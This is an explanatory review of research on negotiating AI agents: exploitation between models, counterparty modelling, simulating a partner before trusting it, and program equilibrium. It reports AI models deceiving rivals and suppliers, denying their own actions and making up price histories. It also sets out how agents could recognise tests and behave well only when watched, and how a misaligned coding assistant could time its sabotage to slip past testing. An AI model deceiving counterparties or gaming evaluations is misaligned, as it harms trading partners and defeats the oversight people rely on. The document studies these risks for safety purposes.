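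Calling a share exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton thesis on the same experiments, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the Nash bargaining solution for the items and the treaties, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For a bicycle worth $40 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, the price *x* that maximises (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*) is $70. A buyer who pays $50 gets $20 more than this standard allows. The index measures such unfair shares whether the buyer predicted what the seller would accept or the seller's agent asked for too little. For the public projects, the thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, in which agents pay according to how much they benefit.

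The rules of the game affected how much a weak agent lost. Zhang and colleagues report that outcomes between agents of different capability were more stable in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. However, the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic accords, so a treaty may not protect the weaker side much. Letting a model reason more before it answered didn't reliably help it. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was fiercest, results no longer rose steadily with capability.

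General capability may also be a poor guide to which agent wins a negotiation. Liang and Xu found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than the model's capability rank. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain captured more than twice as much of the gain as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

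### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run businesses, has agents compete in Vending-Bench Arena. In the single-player version, a model starts with a vending machine and $500 and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can deal with one another.

Some agents have profited from a rival's difficulties. Claude World reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that it could make money from the shortage and sold goods to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22 to 75%. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it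 could dictate the competitor's prices.

In these cases, a model acted on a belief about its rival, but that alone doesn't make every case exploitation of a prediction. GPT-5.2 needed stock whether or not Opus 4.6 knew it, and expensive stock may have been better than an empty machine. Opus 4.6's price should be compared with what it would have charged a rival it didn't think was desperate. Misleading a rival about suppliers is a clearer case of exploitation if the rival followed the advice, because the rival would have done better without it.

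Winning in the Arena doesn't require any of this. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances for three models, from six runs each on their own and four Arena games:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but it was already the best of the three models at running a machine alone. It led the runner-up by about $3,900 alone and $2,400 in the Arena, so there is no sign that it made extra money from weaker rivals, though four games are too few to rule that out. The three models didn't collude on prices, but all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories.

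### Bargaining skill without prediction

A worse price for the weaker agent doesn't show that the stronger agent won by modelling it. An agent can get better prices from everyone by asking for more, keeping to its budget and waiting for a second bidder, without predicting anything about the agent it faces. The remedy also depends on the cause. An owner whose agent asks for too little can give it a higher asking price, but that won't help much against a counterparty that has worked out the lowest offer the agent will accept.

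An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the same pair of agents and changing only the information given to the stronger one. For example, an Opus buyer could negotiate with a Haiku seller many times over the same goods, and read a record of the seller's past bargaining before half of the negotiations. If the buyer paid less in that half, the difference would measure how much the seller lost by being predictable. But the record would help only if the buyer used it, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models often infer the other side's preferences without reliably acting on them.

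## Do negotiating agents use what they know about the other side?

Predicting a counterparty helps an agent only if the agent bargains differently as a result. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether language models do this. Some were told what the other side wanted, but they mostly failed to benefit. Agents did better in a Google experiment that let them test each offer on a simulated counterparty before making it.

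### Ten terms in a car sale

In the first experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered, which the researchers redrew at random for every trial. They scored each side's result from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its ideal one. With so many terms, both sides can gain by trading one term for another. For example, a seller who cares mostly about price can offer an extended warranty to a buyer who will pay more for it.

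Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. In some trials, one or both also received a list of the other side's preferences, ranked as critical, important or flexible. The prompt told agents with the list to always demand something in return for conceding the other side's critical items, and to offer just enough for the other side to accept.

| Who had the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
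|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, telling the seller what the buyer wanted again raised the buyer's score, this time by 0.070, and did nothing for the seller's. The lists did raise the combined score, from 1.096 with no lists to 1.148 with two.

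### Beliefs and offers

To check whether the agents had ignored the list, the researchers had another language model read each agent's private reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side, such as "wants a lower price". They counted a belief as correct if it was about one of the five terms that mattered most to the other side and had the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, more than about 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs were correct. This shows only that these buyers had taken in the list, since it gave them the answers. But agents without a list also did better than chance, so they were inferring something from the conversation.

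The researchers then calculated two numbers for each revised offer:

concession = the sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms on which the agent had a belief about the other side

own gain = the average of *s* × Δ over the terms the agent itself cared about most

Here Δ is the change in the offered value, and *d* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. Similarly, *s* is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

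Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price, and cuts it by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The concession is (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. Suppose also that the seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it leaves the allowance unchanged, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05, which is a loss. If it also cuts the allowance by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, so it comes out ahead despite conceding on price.

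Most of the Qwen agents' concessions were gifts, which gained them almost nothing or left them worse off. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers usually moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, so with a better list they could give it away more precisely. Where the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

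The own-gain measure covers one offer at a time, so it misses a concession that the other side repays in its next message. But the final scores include any such repayment, and they don't show the informed side gaining either. A more serious limitation is that the prompt also pushed the agents to reach a deal. It instructed them to treat any deal above their minimum as better than none and, later in the negotiation, to converge. Agents instructed to hold out might have made better use of the same list.

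In the sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when models bargained against copies of themselves. The correlation between opening and final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some correlation is expected, because a seller with higher costs has good reason to open and settle higher. But many of the sellers opened at 50 regardless of what the item had cost them.

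A counterparty could exploit this habit by naming an extreme price first, without knowing anything about the agent's preferences. Anchoring did affect the sellers in the coffee market, but it rarely pushed them into a loss.

### A template for trades

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* also tested a template as a fix for the problem. Before every offer, both agents had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package combining the two. The third column below shows how far the average deal was from the nearest efficient one, meaning a deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other.

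| Condition | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, template | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Two lists, no template | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Two lists, template | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The lists brought the deals closer to efficiency, but the template didn't. With the template, negotiations among informed agents also failed more often, in 20% of trials instead of 13%. The agents could fill in the template sensibly, but their plans didn't fit together. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

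Asking both agents to plan one step ahead didn't make the pair bargain better. Because both always used the template, the experiment can't show whether one agent would gain by planning its trades against another that didn't.

### Trying out offers on a simulated counterparty

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a way to look further ahead. The agents negotiated repeatedly with the same counterparty and could consult the record of earlier rounds. The record alone did not help much. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, with 49 combinations of instructions, they mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

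The new method adds a second language model that plays the part of the counterparty. Each time the agent has to send a message, it goes through these steps:

1. It reviews the earlier negotiations, thinks of five strategies, and writes a message and offer for each.
2. The second model reads the same record, summarises how the counterparty tends to behave, and predicts its reply to each offer.
3. The agent and the second model play out the rest of the negotiation from each of the five openings.
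4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest payoff in these rehearsals.

This is fictitious play adapted to conversation. Negotiators rarely send the same message twice, so the second model has to generalise from the record instead of just counting past moves. When the counterparty's response is uncertain, the model's prompt instructs it to assume the best outcome for the agent, which encourages the agent to try offers it might otherwise never test.

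Imperfect rehearsals can still be useful. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a plan's predicted payoff is at most the sum of the errors in predicting each reply. In a ten-turn negotiation, the counterparty replies five times, so if the predicted probabilities for each reply are off by at most 5 percentage points, the predicted payoff is off by at most 25% of the maximum.

They tested the method in two games. In one, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 haggled over a price. In the other, two agents traded two resources. Each held 25 units of the resource it valued at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of the one it valued at 2.5. The two agents' values were reversed, so if each gave the other all 25 units of the resource it valued less, both would gain 50.

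The table shows how much three methods improved results over the same model answering normally, when the counterparty ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit, so the numbers are best used to compare the methods.

| Agent and role | Judges five offers without rehearsing | Imagines all the rehearsals in one response | Rehearses with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
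| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, exchange, first to move | 20.7 | 16.8 | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, exchange, second to move | 1.6 | −11.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3, buyer | 4.1 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | 18.1 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3, exchange, first to move | −0.1 | −4.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3, exchange, second to move | 24.7 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
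| Llama 3.3, seller | 10.6 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3, exchange, first to move | −3.8 | −16.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3, exchange, second to move | 9.6 | 10.3 | 6.1 |

Rehearsing with a second model beat both alternatives in 11 of the 12 rows, though several of the differences are smaller than the margins of error. The first column is the best comparison for judging what prediction adds, because those agents also wrote five offers and picked one. Rehearsals made little difference to Qwen3 as a seller, where it gained 18.5 with them and 18.1 without, but as a buyer it gained 10.0 with them and only 4.1 without. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help, and it reduced Qwen3's result by 7.2 when it moved first in the exchange game.

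The method also worked against other counterparties. A Gemini agent improved as follows:

| Counterparty | Gain as buyer | Gain as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama | 5.6 | 5.2 |

When the same agent judged the offers without rehearsing, it gained at most 2.2, and its result fell in all three seller roles. Rehearsing still helped when Liu and colleagues redrew the counterparty's cost or budget before each negotiation, so the agent wasn't just memorising a price that had worked before.

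In the haggling game, a better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so part of these gains is probably exploitation. Some may also come from closing deals that would otherwise have failed. The exchange game leaves more room for both sides to gain, and the two agents earned the most in total there when both rehearsed. The main disadvantage of rehearsing is that it uses many more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With four candidate offers per turn, a Gemini agent used about 11 times as many tokens as when it answered normally. With ten, it used about 29 times as many and gained almost nothing more than with four.

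### Knowing what to do with it

The two results are consistent if a language model can hold accurate beliefs about a counterparty without automatically working out what those beliefs imply for its next offer. The car sellers knew that the buyer wanted a certain interior, but apparently didn't consider what would happen if they withheld it until the buyer raised the price. Rehearsing each offer separately shows what would follow from it through the end of the negotiation, whereas the trade template stopped at the next exchange.

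This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has tried the rehearsal method in the car sale. The two experiments also gave agents different knowledge. One supplied a list of the other side's preferences, while the other supplied a record of its past negotiations, which also shows how it behaves when it doesn't get what it wants.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that could help separate these explanations. The agent negotiates a price with a simulated counterparty whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden. Because the researchers wrote the counterparty's rules, they can calculate the best possible strategy against it and compare that strategy's payoff with the agent's under three conditions: the agent has to infer the hidden facts, is given the exact probabilities that the evidence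 supports, or is told the facts.

Suppose the best strategy earns 10 on average, and the agent earns 6 unaided, 6.5 when given the probabilities and 7 when given the facts. Better inference would then recover 0.5 of the missing 4, and removing the remaining uncertainty would recover another 0.5. The agent would lose the other 3 because it doesn't act well on what it knows. The car sale suggests that this last loss is large for many-sided deals, at least for the two models tested there.

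Some facts about the other side are much easier to use than others. A seller that learns a buyer's budget can ask for exactly that amount, but one that learns the buyer's views on ten terms has to plan a series of trades. This may explain why the informed car sellers gained nothing, while buyers that revealed their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' market sometimes overpaid.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations with one another. They reported in June 2026 that some agents gained by getting the other side to reveal its position. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the real price limit out of the agent's instructions and having a separate program approve or reject the final price.

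Warmth also helped agents in the competition. Liang and Xu cite this as evidence that an agent's style of language affects whether it reaches a deal and how much value the deal creates. A friendly agent can benefit without predicting anything about its counterparty. In Liang and Xu's own supply-chain experiment, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations when they could talk and 96.4% when they could exchange only numbers. Language mattered less there, perhaps because the offers were already in a fixed format.

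### Does it help to know which model the counterparty uses?

An agent that knows nothing about a particular seller may still know which company made the seller's model, and in Liang and Xu's experiment the division of the gain depended heavily on the company. A seller with a production cost of 30 a unit negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer that could resell each unit at 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The table gives the buyer's share of the gain when the leading models from three companies faced each other and themselves:

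| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini 3 Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the softest seller. Its private reasoning was brief, and it tended to answer offers by adding a margin to its cost. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92% of the gain in its first offer. The companies' models kept their general tendencies when Liang and Xu removed all conversation, so an owner can't hide those tendencies by restricting an agent to numerical offers.

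These differences don't show that one agent predicted another's behavior and exploited it. The prompts didn't identify the other side's model, so Gemini 3 Pro couldn't have planned in advance to take advantage of Qwen3-Max. It may have adapted to the offers it received, or it may have asked every seller for a lot and Qwen3-Max agreed.

An owner could use the table to choose a negotiator, but it is less useful for this than it looks. Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer against all three sellers, so a buyer would choose it whichever model the seller used. As a seller, GPT-5.2 did best against two of the buyers and was only 0.4 percentage points behind Gemini 3 Pro against the third. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest in mixed pairings because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer. But that average includes its games against the soft Qwen3-Max seller, which the Qwen3-Max buyer faced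 only when playing against itself.

Knowing the model's family is more useful for deciding whom to deal with and how much to ask for. A buyer that can choose its supplier would look for one that uses Qwen3-Max, and might open with a lower offer than it would risk with other suppliers. Nobody has measured how much the buyer would gain by doing this. Liang and Xu warn that the exact shares apply only to the versions they tested, and will change as companies update their models.

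Knowing the counterparty's model family could be far more useful to an agent that rehearses its offers, because the agent could have the counterparty's own model play the other side. Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided this. When both sides used Gemini 2.5 Flash, they had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite play the counterparty, so that the agent wouldn't be predicting a copy of itself. Their gains therefore came from imitations based on past behaviour. Rehearsing with the counterparty's own model might be more accurate, though it would still lack the counterparty's private instructions. Liang and Xu recommend that firms simulate a particular pairing of models before letting their agents negotiate, and a counterparty could run the same simulation to look for weaknesses.

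## Simulating a partner before trusting it

A buyer that can run a copy of a seller's agent can search it for weaknesses, but can also find out whether the agent will keep its side of a deal. The seller may welcome that check, because a buyer who can't make it may refuse to deal. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues modelled such checks as games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do. The option to check helps both players in some of these games but hurts one or both in others.

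### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers to have its AI system invest the money, which would earn a $50,000 profit for the two of them to split. But Bobble could instead instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Because Bobble would make only $25,000 by cooperating, Alice declines the offer and neither of them gains anything.

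Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn whether it will cooperate. If it will, she invests, and if not, she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to the fact. The payoffs in thousands of dollars are as follows, with Alice's first:

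| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The simulation doesn't make cooperation certain. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, but then Bobble would do better to defect. In the cooperative equilibrium both randomise, and each one's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

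Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. Alice's average payoffs are:

- trusting blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*
- simulating first: 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d*

These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates it. It gets 150 by defecting, but only when she trusts blindly. The expected payoffs are equal when she trusts blindly 25/150 = 1/6 of the time, so she simulates it the other 5/6.

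Alice gains $16,250 on average (25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, in thousands of dollars), and Bobble gains $25,000. She loses her savings only when the AI defects and she hasn't checked, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

The old outcome is still possible. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, a check isn't worth $7,000 to her, so she walks out without one. Bobble can't gain by changing its plans.

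### Why cheaper checks don't mean more checks

If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still check 5/6 of the time in equilibrium, but the AI would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%.

A check saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so at a defection rate of 7% it is worth $7,000 to her on average. If a check cost only $1,000, she would check every time, and Bobble would have to defect less. She would be willing to skip some checks again only once the defection rate fell to 1%. She would then check as often as before, because that frequency depends on Bobble's payoffs, which the price of a check doesn't affect. Her average gain would rise to $23,750, while Bobble would still get $25,000. If a check cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear and she would walk out.

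Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in every game of this type. As the cost changes, the simulated player adjusts its strategy in proportion and the simulator's strategy stays the same, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

Alice could do better if she could commit to simulating Bobble. If Bobble knew that she would do so slightly more than 5/6 of the time, it would do best to cooperate every time. She would then gain $25,000 minus 5/6 of $7,000, or about $19,170. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, an informal post by a game theorist, argues more generally that a test is much less useful unless the tester can commit to running it properly and acting on the result.

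### Who gains from a simulation

Kovařík and colleagues define trust games broadly, as games in which the simulated player has a best action to commit to and both players do better after that commitment than in any equilibrium without it. In the investment game, Bobble would commit to cooperating if it could, so the only obstacle is that Alice can't rely on it to cooperate. They prove that, apart from some games with tied payoffs, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

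In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain from the simulation. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10, and the other wins 1 point for guessing it and loses 1 for missing. Without simulating the picker, the guesser is right 10% of the time and loses an average of 0.8 points. If it gives up 0.1 points to simulate the picker, it is right every time and gains 0.9.

Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. One of them protects her share with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to steal the money, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send him to jail. If he could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would take the money. She expects this and turns down the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

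In some other games, the players profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Either player can refuse to take part, and the deal is unfair to one if nobody simulates and to the other if the simulator always does.

In general, it is hard to work out whether simulation will help in a game. But when a game has no tied payoffs and simulation is cheap, a computer can quickly find every equilibrium. The paper therefore advises checking the particular game before making simulation available or changing its price.

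### A simulation that hurts the simulator

A player can lose from being able to simulate even when it's free and voluntary. In the commitment game below, the row player can simulate the column player, and its payoffs come first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the row player does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). The row player responds with Down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

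Now suppose simulation is free and the column player expects the row player to use it. If the column player chooses Left, the row player will see this and play Down, which leaves the column player with 1. If the column player chooses Right, the row player will play Up, which gives the column player 2. So the column player chooses Right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

Even without simulation, the column player would want to commit to Right, but nobody would believe it, because Left gives it a higher payoff against any fixed move. Simulation reveals the column player's choice before the row player acts, so it works as a commitment. The row player can't recover its loss by ignoring the simulation, because it can get at most 1 against Right.

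The old equilibrium still exists, because the row player gains nothing by simulating if the column player expects Down and chooses Left. The equilibrium disappears only if somebody pays the row player to simulate, because the row player will then simulate every time. Being able to simulate therefore risks the loss of one unit, and whether that loss occurs depends on what the column player expects.

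This risk remains even if simulating slightly lowers the row player's payoff. If each simulation lowers that payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and the column player chooses Right 95% of the time. The row player averages 0.95, still less than half of what it had before.

### Partners that randomise

Alice learns exactly what the AI will do from her $7,000 check. If the AI chose its action with a physical random-number generator she couldn't predict, she could learn only how likely it was to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues show in their 2024 sequel that such randomness can make the check useless.

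In a version with slightly different payoffs, Alice and Bob, who owns the agent, each gain 20 if the agent cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the agent lowers Alice's payoff by 2.

Suppose Bob's agent cooperates with probability *q*. Once Alice has simulated it, she will trust it if 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is at least zero, so *q* must be at least 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob has no reason to set *q* any higher, because at 83.3% he averages 33.3, compared with the 20 he would get from an agent that always cooperates.

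But Alice now breaks even on trusting the agent and has paid 2 for the simulation. Bob could cover her cost by raising *q* to 85%, but she will already have paid by the time she decides whether to trust, so he gains nothing from the increase. She therefore stops simulating. Bob would then send an agent that always defects, so she walks out.

This problem isn't limited to the investment example. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulated agent sees the other player's move before choosing its own, learning only the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume only that the simulated agent never picks an outcome that both players could improve on.

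Alice's position improves if she can trust the agent partially. For example, she might secretly register her business where taxes are higher but the banks are more secure. This halves the profit, but it also limits what the agent can steal:

| Alice's choice | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts it fully | Both gain 20 | Alice loses 100, Bob gains 100 |
| Trusts it partially | Both gain 10 | Alice loses 25, Bob gains 25 |
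| Walks out | Neither gains | Neither gains |

The agent can't tell how far Alice trusts it. After simulating, she prefers full trust to partial trust only if 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is at least 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*), so *q* must be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. If Bob sets *q* just below that, she switches to partial trust and his average falls from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore sets *q* at 88.2%, which leaves her with an average of 5.9 before the cost of the check.

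In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% agent 92% of the time and an agent that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates the agent about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without checking. Her average payoff is 3.4 and his is 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of games with several levels of trust, as long as the agent's owner gains enough from full trust. Alice also needs a safer option that is still attractive when the agent is somewhat unreliable, so that Bob loses her full trust before she is down to breaking even.

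Unpredictable randomness can also help both sides. In the password example, the partner could have a generator choose the password. A simulation would then reveal only that every password was equally likely, and she could safely start the business.

### Can an agent tell that it is in a simulation?

If Bobble's AI could recognise every simulation, it would cooperate in the sandbox and steal the real money. Alice would learn nothing from a successful test, so she would go back to walking out. Kovařík and colleagues warned in 2023 that as agents grew more capable, it might become difficult to prevent them from recognising simulations.

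An agent can defeat tests without being good at recognising them. Suppose the AI defects only when it is certain that a deal is real, and it is certain in 10% of real deals. It would pass every simulation. If Alice always trusted it, Bobble would average $37,500 instead of $25,000, and Alice would average $12,500 instead of $25,000, before the cost of a check.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that much simpler products have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but rejected them several months after a software update. People designed the deception in these cases, as Bobble might, but it can also arise without a designer. In one experiment, researchers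 tried to keep simulated organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate in certain episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

The paper illustrates the danger with a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. What a pass is worth depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

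- If it writes insecure code 1% of the time whatever the situation, it has about a 0.004% chance of passing. After a pass, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is below 1 in 20,000.
- If it recognises every test, it always passes. The probability stays at 50%, and it can sabotage all 10,000 uses.
- If it can't recognise tests but wants to do as much damage as possible, it does best to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then passes 37% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only to 27%. But it would sabotage only about ten of the 10,000 uses.

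Testing can limit the damage a dishonest agent does, even when passing a test is weak evidence of honesty, as long as the agent can't tell the tests from real use.

### How well language models recognise tests

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how this ability develops, using tests that Apollo Research and OpenAI had run on OpenAI's o3 model. During one stretch of training to improve o3's capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tests. o3 may have recognised more of the tests without writing that it had.

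Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. A customer who relied on a test the agent recognised would therefore expect the agent to behave better than it will.

Incentives also seem to affect how often a model considers whether it is being tested. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often about being evaluated. This increase did not occur when they said instead that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. Simulations of trading partners may be especially vulnerable to this, because an untrustworthy agent has a strong reason to work out whether the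 deal is real.

Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it noticed the test. Late in its capabilities training, o3 was given a scenario that tempted it to falsify records. It reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. The released model reasoned this way in 2.7% of samples and misbehaved in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had become honest or had learned not to write such thoughts down.

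Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognize tests by asking them directly. They gave 12 models transcripts of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about each, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

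The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones, so later models may do better. But the models' answers depended partly on the style of the model that wrote the transcript. In a separate comparison, every model rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real sessions written by other models.

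Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. The scores don't measure whether a model would act on what it noticed, or how often it could be certain that a situation was real. An agent would need that certainty to pass every simulation and still steal, and a model could score 0.89 without ever having it.

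Real use provides a little evidence on this. OpenAI's monitoring flagged reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and manual review confirmed it. None of the confirmed cases showed the model recognizing that it was in real use. But those models were mostly answering ordinary requests, and had much less to gain from finding out than an agent deciding whether to steal $150,000.

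### Making a simulation harder to recognise

Alice could make the simulation more realistic by having the copy read the same messages and documents she plans to use in the real deal. This gives her an advantage over the designer of a general benchmark. But *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that realistic simulation gets harder as agents become more intelligent, because they base their behaviour on more details of their situation and a test has to match all of them. For example, if Bobble's AI can check whether $100,000 has really arrived in its account, the simulation has to include a convincing fake bank.

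She could also try to make real deals look like tests. An agent that thinks any deal might be a simulation has a reason to cooperate in all of them, and Hobbhahn's finding suggests this can work on current models. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring may misbehave whenever it believes nobody is watching.

Even a perfect simulation doesn't help Alice if Bobble gives her one program and runs another, or changes the program after she tests it. She needs proof that the AI handling her money is the one she simulated. Special hardware or cryptography can sometimes provide that proof. The model also assumes that only Alice can simulate the other side. If Bobble's AI could simulate her agent too, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and they might never finish.

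## Programs that read each other before acting

Alice could inspect Bobble's AI, but the AI couldn't inspect her. If two agents can instead read each other's source code, they can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. But each agent's choice then depends on the other's, which creates a loop. Researchers have found two ways to end this loop. One limits the length of the proofs an agent looks for, and the other stops a chain of simulations at a random point.

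### Cooperating with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the basic set-up in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing to cooperate or defect. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

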